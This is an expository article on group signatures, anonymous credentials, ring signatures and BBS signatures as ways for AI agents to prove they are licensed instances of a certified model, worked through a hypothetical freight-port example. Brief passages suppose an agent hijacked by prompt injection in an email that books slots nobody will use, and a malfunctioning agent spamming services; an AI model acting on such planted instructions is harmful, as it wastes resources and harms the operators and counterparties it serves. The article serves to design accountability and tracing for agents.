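# Group signatures and anonymous credentials for proving that AI agents are licensed instances of one certified model

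## What has to be proved, to whom, and the cryptography needed

Group signatures and anonymous credentials are cryptographic tools that let a member of a group prove its membership without revealing which member it is. A group signature shows that some member signed a message, and a designated authority can trace it to the signer. An anonymous credential is a signed set of attributes, such as a licence class and an expiry date. Its holder can prove chosen facts about it without handing it over. David Chaum proposed the anonymous credential in the 1980s for people who would have to show electronic papers many times a day. An AI agent that deals with strangers may similarly have to prove that it is a licensed copy of a model that an outside body has examined, while the firm that runs it would rather not reveal which copy it is or how many others there are.

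### Three freight firms and a port

In a hypothetical example, three freight firms, A, B and C, run 6,000, 3,000 and 1,000 instances of one AI model, 10,000 in all. An instance is one running copy of the model, with its own key, prompt, tools and memory. An outside body has examined the model and licensed its use. The instances bargain with each other over loads, and with a port's agent over unloading slots and storage. This setting is close to current practice. The logistics company C.H. Robinson (2026) reports hundreds of connected AI agents in its operations, and MHL News' *AI Agent for Freight Procurement* (2026) describes a commercial agent that selects carriers, benchmarks rates and negotiates.

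Before it commits a scarce slot, the port needs to know that its counterparty runs the certified model and not an altered or unlicensed one, that the licence is still valid, and that the proof is fresh, not a replay of someone else's. It also needs a means of redress if the deal goes wrong. It does not need to know which of the 10,000 instances is calling, but sometimes it must know which firm to invoice. In that case the anonymity set, meaning the members that the port cannot rule out as the prover, shrinks from 10,000 instances to that firm's fleet, which is only 1,000 for firm C.

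The firms want to hide how many instances they run, which instance serves which customer, and which deals involved the same instance. A rival could use A's fleet size to estimate how much business A can handle. An instance that works for one shipper for months brings that shipper's routes and volumes into every negotiation, so a record of which instance serves whom is close to a customer list. Linking deals can also weaken a firm's bargaining position. If an instance refuses the port's price at nine o'clock and the port recognises it when it returns at eleven, the port can guess that the firm found no better offer.

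### What an ordinary certificate gives away

An ordinary certificate is a file in which an authority signs the statement that a public key belongs to a particular holder. The internet's certificate standard, quoted by Mandelberg (2012) in *RFC Errata*, requires each certificate to have a serial number that its authority uses only once, so the authority's name and the serial number together identify a single certificate. If each instance shows its own certificate, the port can use its log to link all of that instance's deals. If the port and firm B compare logs, they can follow one of A's instances across both.

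The port can also estimate the fleet size from its log. Suppose the authority numbers C's certificates in order from 1, and the port has seen 20 of them, the highest being 955. The standard estimate of the total is the highest number plus the average gap, which gives 955 + 955/20 − 1, or about 1,002, with an error of around 50. Allied statisticians used this method on captured German tanks in the Second World War. They estimated that Germany built 244 tanks in June 1941. Conventional intelligence had estimated 1,550, and German records later showed 271.

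Random serial numbers, which web certificate authorities now have to use, prevent that calculation, but the port can still estimate the fleet's size from how many serials recur. If it records 600 different serials from firm A one week and 600 the next, and 60 appear in both, then a tenth of the second week's callers had also called in the first. This suggests that the first week's 600 were a tenth of the fleet, which would therefore have 600 × 600 / 60 = 6,000 instances. The estimate assumes that the fleet did not change and that every instance is equally likely to call. Neither assumption holds exactly, but even a much rougher figure would be useful to a competitor.

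Proposals for agents at the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes the internet's technical standards, mostly keep the identifier. *A2A-Auth* (IETF, 2026), a draft on authentication between agents, requires every agent to have a workload identifier and credentials cryptographically bound to it. Rosomakho and Salowey (2025), in *Workload Identifier*, let whoever assigns the identifier decide what it names, which may be one running instance, a software version, or a role. They warn that the identifier can reveal details of a deployment and advise keeping it as uninformative as possible.

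A vaguer identifier does not solve the firms' problem, because the certificate still contains the instance's public key, and a key that is the same on every visit works as a serial number. The firms could instead give all 10,000 instances the same certificate and key. Many organisations already do something similar. *AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) reports that 45.6% of organisations run their agents on shared access keys and only 21.9% treat agents as having identities of their own. Sharing a key hides the instance very well, but a thief who copies the key once can run any number of unlicensed agents that are indistinguishable from the honest ones, and the only way to stop them is to cancel the key for everybody. The firms therefore need a separate key for each instance, used in a way that does not let the port tell the instances apart.

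Even that leaves the traffic exposed. Dangol (2026), in *From Privacy to Workflow Integrity*, studied agents that communicate over A2A, a protocol for exchanging tasks between agents of different vendors, and assumed that encryption hid the full contents of every message. Using only endpoints, timing and message sizes, a classifier identified the type of task at six times the rate of chance. In a live testbed, an adversary using only this metadata recognised workflows from their opening steps and took the competing action first in nearly every contested round. Dangol found ordinary machine-to-machine traffic at least as easy to read, so the new danger is who can watch and how fast they can act. Of the 1,424 public agent endpoints in Dangol's crawl, 75% were behind three hosting providers. Searching for a counterparty also leaks information. Iannone and Fressancourt (2026), in *DAWN Privacy*,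 give the example of a company whose agent looks for computing clusters just before a product launch. An instance that always calls the port from the same address is recognisable whatever it proves, so a credential scheme can only protect firms that also stop their network addresses from identifying them.

### The roles

Seven parties appear in the schemes that follow, and one organisation can often fill several of the roles.

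| Role | What it does | In the example | May also be |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Trains the model | An AI company | Operator, issuer |
| Certifier | Examines the model and licenses its use | An inspection body | Issuer |
| Issuer | Holds the secret key that admits members to the group | The inspection body, or a contractor | Certifier, opener |
| Operator | Runs instances and wants its deployment kept private | Firms A, B and C | Developer |
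| Instance | Holds a member's key and proves membership | Any of the 10,000 | Verifier |
| Verifier | Checks the proof | The port's agent, or another firm's instance | Instance |
| Opener | Can find out which member made a given group signature | A body that answers to a court | Issuer, certifier |

Other designs divide the roles differently. *AgentDID* (2026) gives each agent a registered identifier. Its roles are an issuer, a verifier, a holder (the agent itself) and a controller, which creates the agent's keys and registers the agent. It has no opener, and one would have little to do because agents show their identifiers at every meeting.

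Some combinations of roles defeat the purpose. An operator that is also the issuer can admit as many unlicensed copies of its own as it likes, and a port that is also the opener can unmask every caller. A developer that certifies its own model gives the port little evidence beyond its own claim. Even when the roles are separate, the certifier may be careless, and the cryptography would still convey its judgement to the port unchanged. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of TrustARC, which certified websites' privacy policies, often without checking them. One study found that sites with its seal were significantly less trustworthy than sites without it.

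### Four meanings of "identity"

People who ask for an agent's identity may want quite different things. Otsuka and colleagues separate four levels.

At the model level, identity is the trained artifact, meaning its weights (the numbers that training produced), architecture and history. It lasts until somebody retrains the model, and all 10,000 instances share it. A model card usually documents this identity, but gives no cryptographic assurance that a running system matches the description. At the agent level, identity is a configuration of system prompt, persona and tools. Firm B might have one configuration for quoting rates and another for chasing late containers. Otsuka and colleagues locate most of the weaknesses at this level, since an attacker can subvert a prompt or steal a credential without changing the model.

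The workload level concerns the particular process running now on a particular machine. One configuration may run as thousands of workloads at once, and each can hold its own short-lived certificate. The certificate authenticates the process but does not establish what it will do next. Delegated identity is a grant of authority traceable to a person or company, such as permission to commit firm B to one booking of up to €40,000. Any of the other three kinds of identity can carry such a grant.

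The membership claim is that an unnamed process holds a key admitted by the issuer and runs the certified model under a current licence. The claim does not cover the prompt or the tools, so B could rewrite its negotiator's instructions between two proofs and the port would see no difference. It does not cover authority either. Flanagan (2026) observes in *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?* that knowing which software makes a request helps very little in deciding whether to allow it, and that a service can check that an agent has authority without learning who granted it. The port therefore needs a separate proof of authority for the booking, and the firms have to make sure that this proof does not identify the instance that the membership proof hides.

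The signature scheme also cannot tie the key to the model by itself. Weights are easy to copy, and Otsuka and colleagues conclude that nobody can ensure an instance is unique without tying it to hardware. The usual candidate for this is remote attestation, in which hardware signs a statement about which software it is running.

### The case for naming every instance

Most current work on agent identity favours openness. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes best practice as a combination of measures that create "traceability by design". *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) recommends a record for each agent that covers the instance, its operator, the person or process that authorised it, its tools, the scope and duration of its authority, and the evidence needed to reconstruct what it did.

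*IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) sets out the reasons at length. It defines an instance more narrowly, as roughly one user's chat session, but the argument still applies. Instances of the same system behave differently because their users give them different instructions, an attacker hijacks one of them, or one malfunctions. A certificate for the whole system is therefore not enough to decide whether to deal with a particular instance.

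In one scenario from Chan and colleagues, an agent malfunctions and starts spamming forums and overloading services. Each service can cancel the agent's access token, but the agent moves on to other services, which can't link its new tokens to the old ones. If all the services see the same ID, the company running the agent receives several complaints about one instance and can shut it down. In another scenario, a user's agent creates sub-agents at several companies to make scam calls, and investigators use the sub-agents' IDs to trace the original agent. They concede that internet address records might also identify it, so the ID would mainly save time. In a third, an auditor checks an agent's history for prompt injections (text planted to hijack a model) and attaches the result to the agent's ID.

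The port could easily face the first of these. Suppose one of B's instances reads an email containing malicious instructions and begins to reserve slots that nobody will use. The port would want to block that instance, leave the other 9,999 alone, and have somebody tell B.

The same two papers list the drawbacks of openness. Services can record IDs, much as advertisers use cookies, and profile the user behind a long-lived instance. Attackers can use a leaked log to learn which agents are worth targeting and which websites to infect in order to reach them. In 2024 Chan and colleagues recommended only limited experiments, chiefly where AI systems move money or contact people, and would have let agents without IDs keep using services. It is also unclear who should answer for an instance once somebody has found it. *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (2026) treats as an open question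 whether an agent's acts belong to its human operator, to the instance, or to a temporary identity created for the task.

Many of the reasons for giving agents IDs don't require a public name. To shut out B's hijacked instance, the port needs a way to revoke one credential after a complaint. To warn B, it needs a trusted party that can trace a single proof. Neither requires the port to recognise honest instances on every visit. Chan and colleagues made a similar point in 2025. They wrote that an agent can be linked to a legal identity without making that identity visible, and that a trusted intermediary could hold it until somebody has good reason to ask. They left open how to provide such an intermediary for agents. One option is the opener of a group signature scheme.

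Unlinkable proofs prevent the port from noticing that one instance has made forty unusual but permissible bookings in a week, which it could do with IDs. The port can't tell whether the bookings came from one instance or forty, and nobody complains because no single booking is wrong. Deciding how much of this ability to restore is probably the hardest design decision in the scheme.

### The cryptographic parts

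A hash function turns an input of any length into a short string, commonly 256 bits. Anyone can compute it, but it is infeasible to find an input that gives a chosen output, or two inputs that give the same output. A digital signature uses a secret key and a public key. The holder of the secret key can sign a message, and anyone with the public key can check that the signature fits the message and the key.

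Most schemes for hiding the signer rest on arithmetic in a group, a set of elements that can be multiplied and divided without leaving the set. A small example uses arithmetic modulo 23, which keeps only the remainder after division by 23. The powers of 2 are then 2, 4, 8, 16, 9, 18, 13, 3, 6, 12, 1, after which they repeat. This group has 11 elements, and exponents count modulo 11. Computing a power from its exponent is easy. For example, 2^7 = 128, which leaves 13. Finding the exponent 7 from 13 is the discrete logarithm problem. Here one can read the answer off the list, but real groups, usually built from elliptic curves, have around 2^256 elements, and no published method lets an ordinary computer find the exponent in a reasonable time. An instance can therefore choose a secret x and publish y = g^x, where g is a fixed public element.

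A zero-knowledge proof convinces a verifier that a statement is true and reveals nothing else. The simplest useful one is Claus Schnorr's proof that somebody knows a secret number x. *Interactive Sigma Proofs* (Orrù and Yun, 2025) calls the three moves of Schnorr's proof commitment, challenge and response. The proof runs as follows with g = 2, secret x = 7 and public y = 13.

1. The prover picks a random number r, say 4, and sends t = g^r = 16.
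2. The verifier replies with a random challenge c, say 5.
3. The prover sends s = r + cx modulo 11. Here 4 + 35 = 39, which leaves 6.

The verifier checks that g^s equals t × y^c modulo 23. The left side is 2^6 = 64, which reduces to 18. On the right, 13^5 reduces to 4, and 16 × 4 = 64, which also reduces to 18. An honest prover always passes the check because both sides equal g^(r + cx).

A prover who does not know x can prepare for one guessed challenge but not for two. If it could answer both c and c′ after sending the same t, with responses s and s′, subtracting the two equations would give s − s′ = (c − c′)x, which anyone can solve for x, so the prover would already have known x. A cheating prover therefore succeeds one time in 11 in the toy group and practically never in a real one. A prover must also never use r twice, because anyone who saw its responses to two different challenges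 could compute x in the same way. This is a hazard for software that an operator can restore from a saved copy, since the restored copy may reuse r.

The verifier learns nothing about x, because an honest verifier could produce the same transcripts alone, with exactly the same probabilities as in a real conversation. It can choose the challenge and the response first, say c = 3 and s = 9, and then solve for the opening move, t = g^s / y^c = 12. These three numbers pass the check, and computing them doesn't require x. The proof is convincing only because the prover has to send t before seeing c.

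A method by Amos Fiat and Adi Shamir removes the back-and-forth between prover and verifier. The prover computes the challenge itself, as a hash of g, y, t and any message it chooses. The prover cannot pick t to suit the challenge, because any change to t changes the hash unpredictably. *Schnorr Non-interactive Zero-Knowledge Proof* (Hao, 2017) specifies this version for ordinary modular arithmetic and for elliptic curves. If the message contains the terms of a booking, the proof serves as a signature on them. If it also contains a random number that the port has just sent, nobody can replay the proof later.

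Schnorr's proof alone does not help the freight firms, because the verifier has to know y, and y is different for every instance. The instance needs commitments to prove things about values that it keeps hidden. (The word here means something more than the first move above.) A commitment works like a sealed envelope. In Torben Pedersen's version, the sender commits to a number m by picking a random r and publishing C = g^m × h^r, where g and h are two elements whose relation nobody knows. Because r is random, C is equally likely to be any element of the group, whatever m is, so it reveals nothing about m. The sender also cannot later claim to have committed to a different number m′, because that would require an r′ with g^m × h^r = g^m′ × h^r′, from which the sender could calculate the discrete logarithm of h. An instance can make a new commitment to the same secret on every visit, and no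 two will look related. Three-move proofs also work for statements about committed numbers, for example that two commitments contain the same number. The current draft standard for this family of proofs, Orrù and Yun's *Sigma Proofs for Linear Relations*, dates from August 2026 and is still under discussion.

The last part is the pairing, which allows exactly one multiplication of hidden exponents. In an ordinary group one can add them, since g^a × g^b = g^(a + b), but there is no known way to multiply them. A pairing is a function e that takes an element from each of two groups and returns an element of a third, so that e(g^a, h^b) = e(g, h)^(ab), where h is now a fixed element of the second group. One multiplication is enough to check a signature. Suppose an issuer has the secret key k and the public key h^k. It signs a message by hashing it to an element M of the first group and computing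 S = M^k. The verifier checks that e(S, h) = e(M, h^k). If the signature is valid, both sides equal e(M, h)^k, and the verifier never needs k. Only certain elliptic curves have pairings that a computer can evaluate quickly.

A membership proof combines these parts. The issuer admits an instance by signing its secret x, and can use a commitment to do so without seeing x. At the port, the instance proves in zero knowledge that it knows some x and the issuer's signature on it. It uses a hash to tie the proof to the port's fresh random number and to the terms of the deal. Each such proof is called a presentation. The port sees neither x nor the signature, and every other value in the proof is freshly random, so two presentations by one instance look no more alike than presentations by two instances of different firms. The only key the port needs to check a proof is the issuer's public key, which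 is the same for all 10,000 instances.

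## Choosing the kind of proof

### Shared keys and ordinary certificates

Sharing one key among all 10,000 instances makes them impossible to tell apart, but a single leak makes the key useless for all of them. If each instance independently has a 1 in 10,000 chance of leaking the key in a given month, the chance of at least one leak that month is 1 − 0.9999^10,000, or about 63%. Nobody could find out which firm was responsible. One key per firm would limit the damage to that firm, but a leak from one of B's instances would still disable all 3,000 of them.

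If each instance has its own certificate, the issuer can cancel one serial number and look up who holds it, but the port recognises the instance on every visit.

A compromise is to give each instance a batch of single-use certificates every morning, say 50, each with a new key, so the port never sees the same key twice. The issuer has to sign 500,000 certificates a day, which is fewer than six a second, and the scheme needs no new cryptography.

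However, the issuer knows which instance received which certificate, and if it shares that record with the port, the port can link every deal. The issuer can therefore act as an opener without anyone's permission. It can also estimate how busy each firm is from the number of certificates the firm requests. Revocation also leaks information, because the issuer does not know which certificates a hijacked instance has already used and has to cancel the whole batch. The port can then look up the cancelled serial numbers in its log and see which of that day's deals belong together. A certificate also shows all its contents at every use, so an unusual licence class or an exact expiry time can identify an instance.

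Firms that trust the issuer completely could reasonably stop here. Designers of identity wallets for people face a similar decision. Bormann and Lehmann (2026) report in *SoK* that current wallet proposals use classic signature schemes, such as the common elliptic-curve scheme ECDSA, and argue that the wallets would benefit greatly from anonymous credentials.

### Blind-signature tokens and ring signatures

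In a blind signature scheme, the instance picks a random serial number and disguises it, the issuer signs the disguised number, and the instance removes the disguise. The result is a token made up of the number and a valid signature on it. The issuer has never seen the number, so it cannot tell which instance it signed the token for. *Revisiting Keyed-Verification Anonymous Credentials* (Orrù, 2024) describes such tokens as show-once credentials and lists Apple's Private Relay and Google One's VPN among their deployments. Their basic security requirement is one-more unforgeability, which means that somebody who has obtained 50 tokens cannot produce 51 valid ones. Tokens are easy to copy, so the port has to keep a list of spent serial numbers, and two ports that accept the same tokens have to share the list.

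Blind signing also removes the remedies that batches had. If B's hijacked instance drew 50 tokens today, the issuer can refuse it more tomorrow, but it cannot pick out those 50 from the other 499,950. Nobody can trace a bad booking to B either. Tokens therefore suit small, one-off requests, such as asking the port for a price, better than bookings that may end in a dispute.

A ring signature needs no issuer to hand out special keys. *How to Leak a Secret* (Rivest, Shamir and Tauman, 2001) introduced the name with the example of a cabinet member who wants to convince a journalist that a leak comes from the cabinet without revealing which member is talking. The signer collects the other members' ordinary public keys, adds its own, and computes a signature that only the holder of one of the matching secret keys could have made. The other members need not agree or even know. A verifier cannot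 identify the signer in a ring of r members with a probability above 1/r, however much computing power it has. The signer chooses the ring, so it also controls how much anonymity it gets (Bender, Katz and Morselli, *Ring Signatures*, 2005).

The 10,000 instances could form a ring if the certifier published a list of licensed public keys. The original ring signature scheme is fast, adding only one or two modular multiplications per member, but each signature lists every member's key and one further number for each key. With 2,048-bit RSA keys, each member adds 256 bytes for the key and about 276 for the number, which makes 5.3 megabytes per presentation. Later ring signatures are much shorter, some of constant length, but the port must still know which keys make up the ring. If the ring has to show which firm to invoice, it can contain only that firm's keys, and the port can count them. Firm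 C would reveal that it has 1,000 instances every time it booked a slot.

Smaller rings have another weakness. Suppose an instance makes a booking with a ring of itself and 99 others chosen at random, and later amends the booking with a new ring chosen the same way. The port knows that one instance made both signatures, so the signer must be in both rings. On average, only about one other member (99 × 99 / 9,999) will also be in both, which leaves the port with about two candidates.

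Ring signatures also offer no way to identify a signer who misbehaves. Linkable ring signatures, a later variant, let a verifier tell when two signatures come from the same signer. But according to *Sponsored Group Signature and its Application to Privacy-preserving Guest Access* (Avizheh, Safavi-Naini and Sun, 2026), the standard construction still has no opener, and its signatures grow in proportion to the size of the ring.

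### Group signatures, attestation and credentials

David Chaum and Eugène van Heyst introduced group signatures in 1991, ten years before ring signatures got their name. In their scheme, a single manager sets up the group, gives each member its own signing key and acts as the opener.

*Foundations of Group Signatures* (Bellare, Micciancio and Warinschi, 2003) gives a construction that shows clearly how opening can work. Each member has an ordinary signing key and a certificate for it. To sign a message, the member signs it with that key, encrypts the signature, the certificate and its identity under the opener's public key, and adds a zero-knowledge proof that the ciphertext contains what it should. The verifier checks the proof without decrypting anything, and the opener decrypts the ciphertext to identify the signer. This construction was too slow to use, but it showed that such a scheme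 can exist. Practical schemes are much more compact. *Group Signatures with Verifier-Local Revocation* (Boneh and Shacham, 2004) describes signatures that are as short as a standard RSA signature, whatever the number of members.

Having an opener weakens anonymity even if it never opens a signature. A signature that can be opened must contain the signer's identity in encrypted form, so the signer stays anonymous only as long as the encryption holds. A ring signature of the 2001 kind contains nothing to decrypt, so a port that stores one for thirty years can learn no more from it than on the first day.

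Joining also requires contact with the manager, which is inconvenient for an operator that starts and stops instances all day. Avizheh and colleagues let an existing member sponsor new ones without contacting the manager. They designed the method for guests in smart buildings, but firm A could use it to admit new instances at any hour. Opening a sponsored member's signature identifies its sponsor, so A would answer for the new instance. However, the member's signatures can be linked to one another, so the port could follow each sponsored instance from deal to deal.

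Direct anonymous attestation is roughly a group signature without an opener. Its designers wanted a computer's security chip to prove that it was genuine without identifying the computer, and Intel's EPID is a related scheme. Direct anonymous attestation replaces tracing with a scope pseudonym, a tag that is constant for one member in one context and unlinkable across contexts. The port could use these tags to notice that one instance had made forty unusual bookings in a week, and could refuse a forty-first. The port could not find out which instance had made them, or recognise that instance at another port.

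Anonymous credentials began as a way to stop organisations from pooling their records about a person. Chaum proposed in 1985 that each organisation should know the person under a different pseudonym. In Orrù's account, the approach that Jan Camenisch and Anna Lysyanskaya developed from 2001 made many-use credentials efficient. It works like the membership proof described earlier, except that the issuer's signature also covers the holder's attributes, and the holder can prove that these have certain properties. An instance could prove that its licence covers bookings of up to €50,000 and has not expired, while hiding the exact limit and the expiry date. Bormann and Lehmann describe a second approach, in which the holder keeps an ordinary ECDSA certificate and uses a general-purpose zero-knowledge proof to show that it has one, so an issuer could keep its existing signing equipment.

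*Foundations of Anonymous Signatures* (Bobolz, Diaz and Kohlweiss, 2024) distinguishes anonymous credentials from group signatures by when they reveal information. A credential reveals chosen facts when the holder presents it, while a group signature reveals the signer afterwards, if an opener intervenes. The paper combines both in one scheme, where separate functions determine what the issuer, the verifier and the opener learn. If the verifier's function always returns 0 and the opener's returns the signer's public key, the scheme works as a group signature. Other choices of functions give anonymous credentials and ring signatures.

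The opener's function is useful to the freight firms because it can name firm B without identifying the instance. That is enough to send a complaint or an invoice to the right place, and B can then find the instance responsible in its own records. However, few real systems use either family. Bobolz and colleagues think this is partly because existing schemes seldom offer the exact mix of privacy and disclosure that a product needs, and engineers who adapt them by hand easily make mistakes.

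### Security properties as games

Informal promises of anonymity are too vague for comparing schemes. Bellare and colleagues complained that earlier papers did not specify whether an attacker could see old signatures, ask for some of them to be opened, or rule out some signers in advance. They therefore defined each property as a game between an attacker and a referee. A scheme has the property if no attacker with realistic computing power wins noticeably more often than chance would allow.

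The anonymity game runs as follows.

1. The referee sets up the group and gives the attacker the public key and the secret keys of all the members.
2. The attacker names two members, 0 and 1, and a message.
3. The referee tosses a coin to choose one of the two, signs the message with that member's key and hands over the signature.
4. The attacker guesses which member's key the referee used.

Before and after step 3, the attacker may have the opener open any signature except the one in question. The attacker's advantage is the probability that it guesses "1" when member 1 signed, minus the probability that it guesses "1" when member 0 signed. The advantage is 0 if the attacker guesses blindly and 1 if it always guesses correctly. The definition requires the advantage to be negligible, meaning that as keys get longer, it shrinks faster than one divided by any polynomial in their length.

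Two candidates are enough to cover a group of 10,000, because an attacker that could even partly narrow down which member made a presentation could tell some pair of members apart. The opening requests also matter in practice, because the port could take a presentation from one of A's instances, alter it slightly, and submit the altered copy with a complaint. If the opener's answer revealed which instance made the original, the scheme would fail the game. Bellare and colleagues found that their construction needed a stronger kind of encryption for this reason.

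In the game for credentials, the facts shown must also be true of both candidates. When presentations to the port name the firm, both candidates must therefore belong to the same firm.

Bellare and colleagues tried several definitions of unlinkability and concluded that it is technically the same property as anonymity. In one definition, the attacker has to distinguish a box that always signs with the same member's key from a box that picks a member at random for each signature. Anonymity implies unlinkability because an attacker that could link signatures would win the anonymity game by signing with member 0's key, which it has, and checking whether the referee's signature links to its own. The equivalence does not carry over to schemes with scope pseudonyms, where signatures in one context are linkable by design and the game has to exclude that comparison.

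Giving the attacker every secret key in step 1 separates two levels of protection. A scheme that withstands this attack has full anonymity, so a thief who steals an instance's key still can't tell which old signatures that instance made. In the weaker test, the attacker does not get the two candidates' keys. A scheme that passes only the weaker test may expose an instance's entire past once its key leaks. If B's instance used such a scheme and was hijacked in March, the port could buy the stolen key and pick out every deal the instance had made since January.

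Designers accept the weaker version because it makes revocation take little work. In Boneh and Shacham's scheme, only the verifiers receive revocation messages. They test each signature against a list of entries for cancelled members, and honest members need not do anything. Anyone who has a member's key can run the same test on that member's signatures, which is why a leak exposes old ones. Libert and Vergnaud built a scheme of this type with backward unlinkability, so that publishing a revocation entry does not expose the signatures a member made earlier. It does not necessarily protect those signatures from a thief who has the key itself. Agents read text from strangers all day and attackers do take them over, so full anonymity is worth some extra work in revocation. The weaker version does have one advantage for operators, since B could use the key of its hijacked instance to find the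 bad bookings, whereas under full anonymity it has to rely on its own logs.

In the traceability game, the attacker wins if it produces a valid signature that the opener cannot open, or one that opens to a member that it has not taken over and that never signed the message. The attacker may take over any number of members, obtain signatures from the rest, and even hold the opener's secret key. With a traceable scheme, all 3,000 of B's instances could pool their keys and still not make a signature that traces to A or to nobody.

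The attacker does not get the issuer's key, because with it the attacker could admit fictitious members. Gennaro, Goldfeder and Ithurburn likewise note in *Fully Distributed Group Signatures* that a dishonest issuer can create bogus credentials that produce valid signatures but cannot be traced to anyone. Krenn, Samelin and Slamanig (2025) show in *Foundations of Dynamic Group Signatures* that little of the guarantee remains when the issuer is dishonest. If the opener is honest, every valid signature still opens to some identity, but that identity may never have properly joined the group.

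In *Foundations of Fully Dynamic Group Signatures*, Bootle, Cerulli and colleagues (2016) found that several schemes with revocation lists let a new member sign for epochs from before it joined. The verifier checked only that the signer was not on that epoch's revocation list, and a member who had not yet joined would not be on it. An instance licensed in June could thus produce a booking that appeared to date from March. They therefore let the attacker win the traceability game if its signature traces to anyone who was not an active member in the epoch concerned.

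Non-frameability protects an honest member from being blamed for signatures it did not make, even if everybody else works together against it. In the 2003 model, the manager generates all the members' secret keys, so a dishonest manager could sign in anyone's name. In 2005, Bellare, Haixia Shi and Chong Zhang separated the issuer from the opener, let members join over time with secrets of their own, and required the opener to prove each accusation in a way that anybody can check. Bootle and colleagues set a stricter test, in which the attacker plays both the issuer and the opener, chooses their keys, and controls all the members but one. The attacker wins if it produces a valid signature that the honest member did not make and an acceptable proof that the member made it. For the freight firms, this means that an instance must generate its own secret and never send it to the issuer.

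A related requirement, tracing soundness, is that nobody can produce valid proofs attributing the same signature to two different members, even if everyone colludes. Otherwise, a corrupt opener could blame a willing accomplice instead of the real signer.

### Who can check the proof

All these games assume that the verifier needs only public information, but some of the fastest credentials require the verifier to have the issuer's secret key. Orrù distinguishes this keyed verification from public verification, where anyone with the issuer's public key can check a presentation. A keyed credential is a message authentication code, a tag created and checked with the same secret key, instead of a signature. It runs on ordinary elliptic curves without pairings, and a presentation with one hidden attribute takes only 224 bytes in Orrù's proposed schemes.

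This suits an organisation that checks its own credentials. The messaging service Signal uses keyed credentials for private groups, and the anonymity network Tor uses them to distribute the addresses of its unlisted entry points. It would be dangerous among the freight firms. Their instances verify one another as well as dealing with the port, so thousands of machines belonging to rival firms would need the issuer's secret key, and any of them could use it to license new instances. The firms could instead send every presentation to the issuer for checking, but the issuer would then see when and where every deal took place, and no one could trade while it was offline.

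Keyed proofs are also poor evidence. If the port has the key, it could have forged the presentation itself, so the presentation gives a court no reason to believe that an instance of B made the booking. Rivest and colleagues show that this deniability can be useful. A company can sign a draft contract with a ring signature whose only two possible signers are itself and the recipient. The recipient knows who signed the draft but cannot prove it to a third party, because the recipient could have made the signature itself. A firm might want its price offers to work this way, so that the port cannot prove them to a competitor, but it would want to be able to prove that the port confirmed a €40,000 booking.

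A system can combine the two kinds of proof. An instance could show the port a publicly verifiable credential once a day and receive a supply of blind tokens issued by the port. The port can check these tokens quickly with its secret key. Only the port accepts them, so it has no reason to share the key.

The port mainly needs to charge the right firm, stop one bad instance and have somebody trace a disputed deal. A publicly verifiable anonymous credential with an identity encrypted for an opener meets all three needs if the designer also adds a means of revocation. If the firms can't agree on an opener they trust, scope pseudonyms are the best substitute, but the port can then only turn an instance away, never have it identified. The table compares the options in their basic forms.

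| Option | Tracing | Revoking one instance | Attributes | Many uses | No central manager |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One shared key | No | No | Only those common to all | Yes | No, somebody must certify the key |
| One certificate per instance | Yes, by the issuer | Yes | All shown every time | Yes, but linkable | No |
| Single-use certificates | Yes, by the issuer | Yes, but may link recent deals | All shown every time | One use each | No |
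| Blind-signature tokens | No | Only by refusing new tokens | Few, if any | One use each | No |
| Ring signature | No | By removing its key from the approved list, if known | Only those common to the ring | Yes | Yes, apart from a trusted list of keys |
| Group signature | Yes, by the opener | With an added mechanism | Membership only | Yes | No |
| Direct anonymous attestation | No, but linkable within a scope | If its key leaks, or within one scope | Membership only | Yes | No |
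| Anonymous credential | Only with an added opener | With an added mechanism | Yes, chosen at each use | Yes | No |

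## Issuing and showing a credential step by step

BBS signatures are the most developed basis for a credential that anyone can check with a public key. Boneh, Boyen and Shacham used them as one component of a group signature in *Short Group Signatures* (2004), and Camenisch and Lysyanskaya soon proposed them for credentials. For years engineers preferred a longer variant, BBS+, because nobody had a correct security proof for the short one. Tessaro and Zhu published one in *Revisiting BBS Signatures* in 2023, and the draft standard then switched to the short form.

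The steps below follow *The BBS Signature Scheme* (Looker, Kalos and colleagues, 2026), a draft from the research group that studies cryptography for the IETF. The draft expired in July 2026 after six months, so details may still change. A companion draft, *Blind BBS Signatures* (Kalos and Bernstein, June 2026), lets the issuer sign a secret that it never sees.

### The issuer's keys

The issuer picks a random secret number k and publishes W = h^k, where h is a fixed element of the second of a pairing's two input groups. W takes 96 bytes on BLS12-381, the elliptic curve used in the draft.

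Everyone also shares a list of public elements from the first group. P is a fixed starting point, and each signed value has its own element. For the freight firms, these could be H1 for the model version, H2 for the licence class, H3 for the expiry date, H4 for the instance's secret key and H5 for a random blinding number. Another element, Q, is paired with a number d, a hash of the issuer's public key, the list of elements and a header. The issuer chooses the header text, such as the name of the licensing programme, and every presentation reveals it.

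A hash function generates the elements, so nobody knows how to write one as a power of another. Someone who knew that H2 was H1^5 could lower the number for the licence class by 1 and raise the number for the model version by 5 without changing the signed product.

### Issuing a credential blindly

1. The instance picks its secret key x and a random number b, and computes the commitment C = H4^x × H5^b.
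2. It sends C to the issuer with a zero-knowledge proof that it knows x and b.
3. The issuer checks the proof and multiplies in the attributes: B = P × Q^d × H1^version × H2^class × H3^expiry × C.
4. The issuer computes a number e as a hash of k, B and d. It then computes A = B^(1/(k + e)).
5. The issuer sends A and e to the instance, which checks them and stores them with x and b.

The pair (A, e) is the signature. It is valid if A^(k + e) = B. The issuer can compute A because it knows k and can therefore divide by k + e in the exponent. The instance does not know k, but it can check the signature with a pairing:

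pair(A, W × h^e) = pair(B, h)

Here e is the number from step 4, and "pair" stands for the pairing. The equation holds because W × h^e equals h^(k + e), and the pairing lets the exponent k + e move from the second group to the first.

The proof in step 2 shows that C contains only powers of H4 and H5, which stops an instance from changing its own attributes. Without the proof, an instance could multiply C by a power of H2. When the issuer added the true licence class in step 3, the exponent of H2 in B would be the sum of the instance's exponent and the true class. The instance could choose its exponent so that this sum equalled the number for a higher class.

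Tessaro and Zhu considered an issuer that signs any element it receives. In an idealised model of attackers, someone who obtains signatures on n elements can't produce valid credentials on more than n sets of attributes. However, the scheme is not a secure signature on the elements themselves, since squaring a signature on C gives a signature on C².

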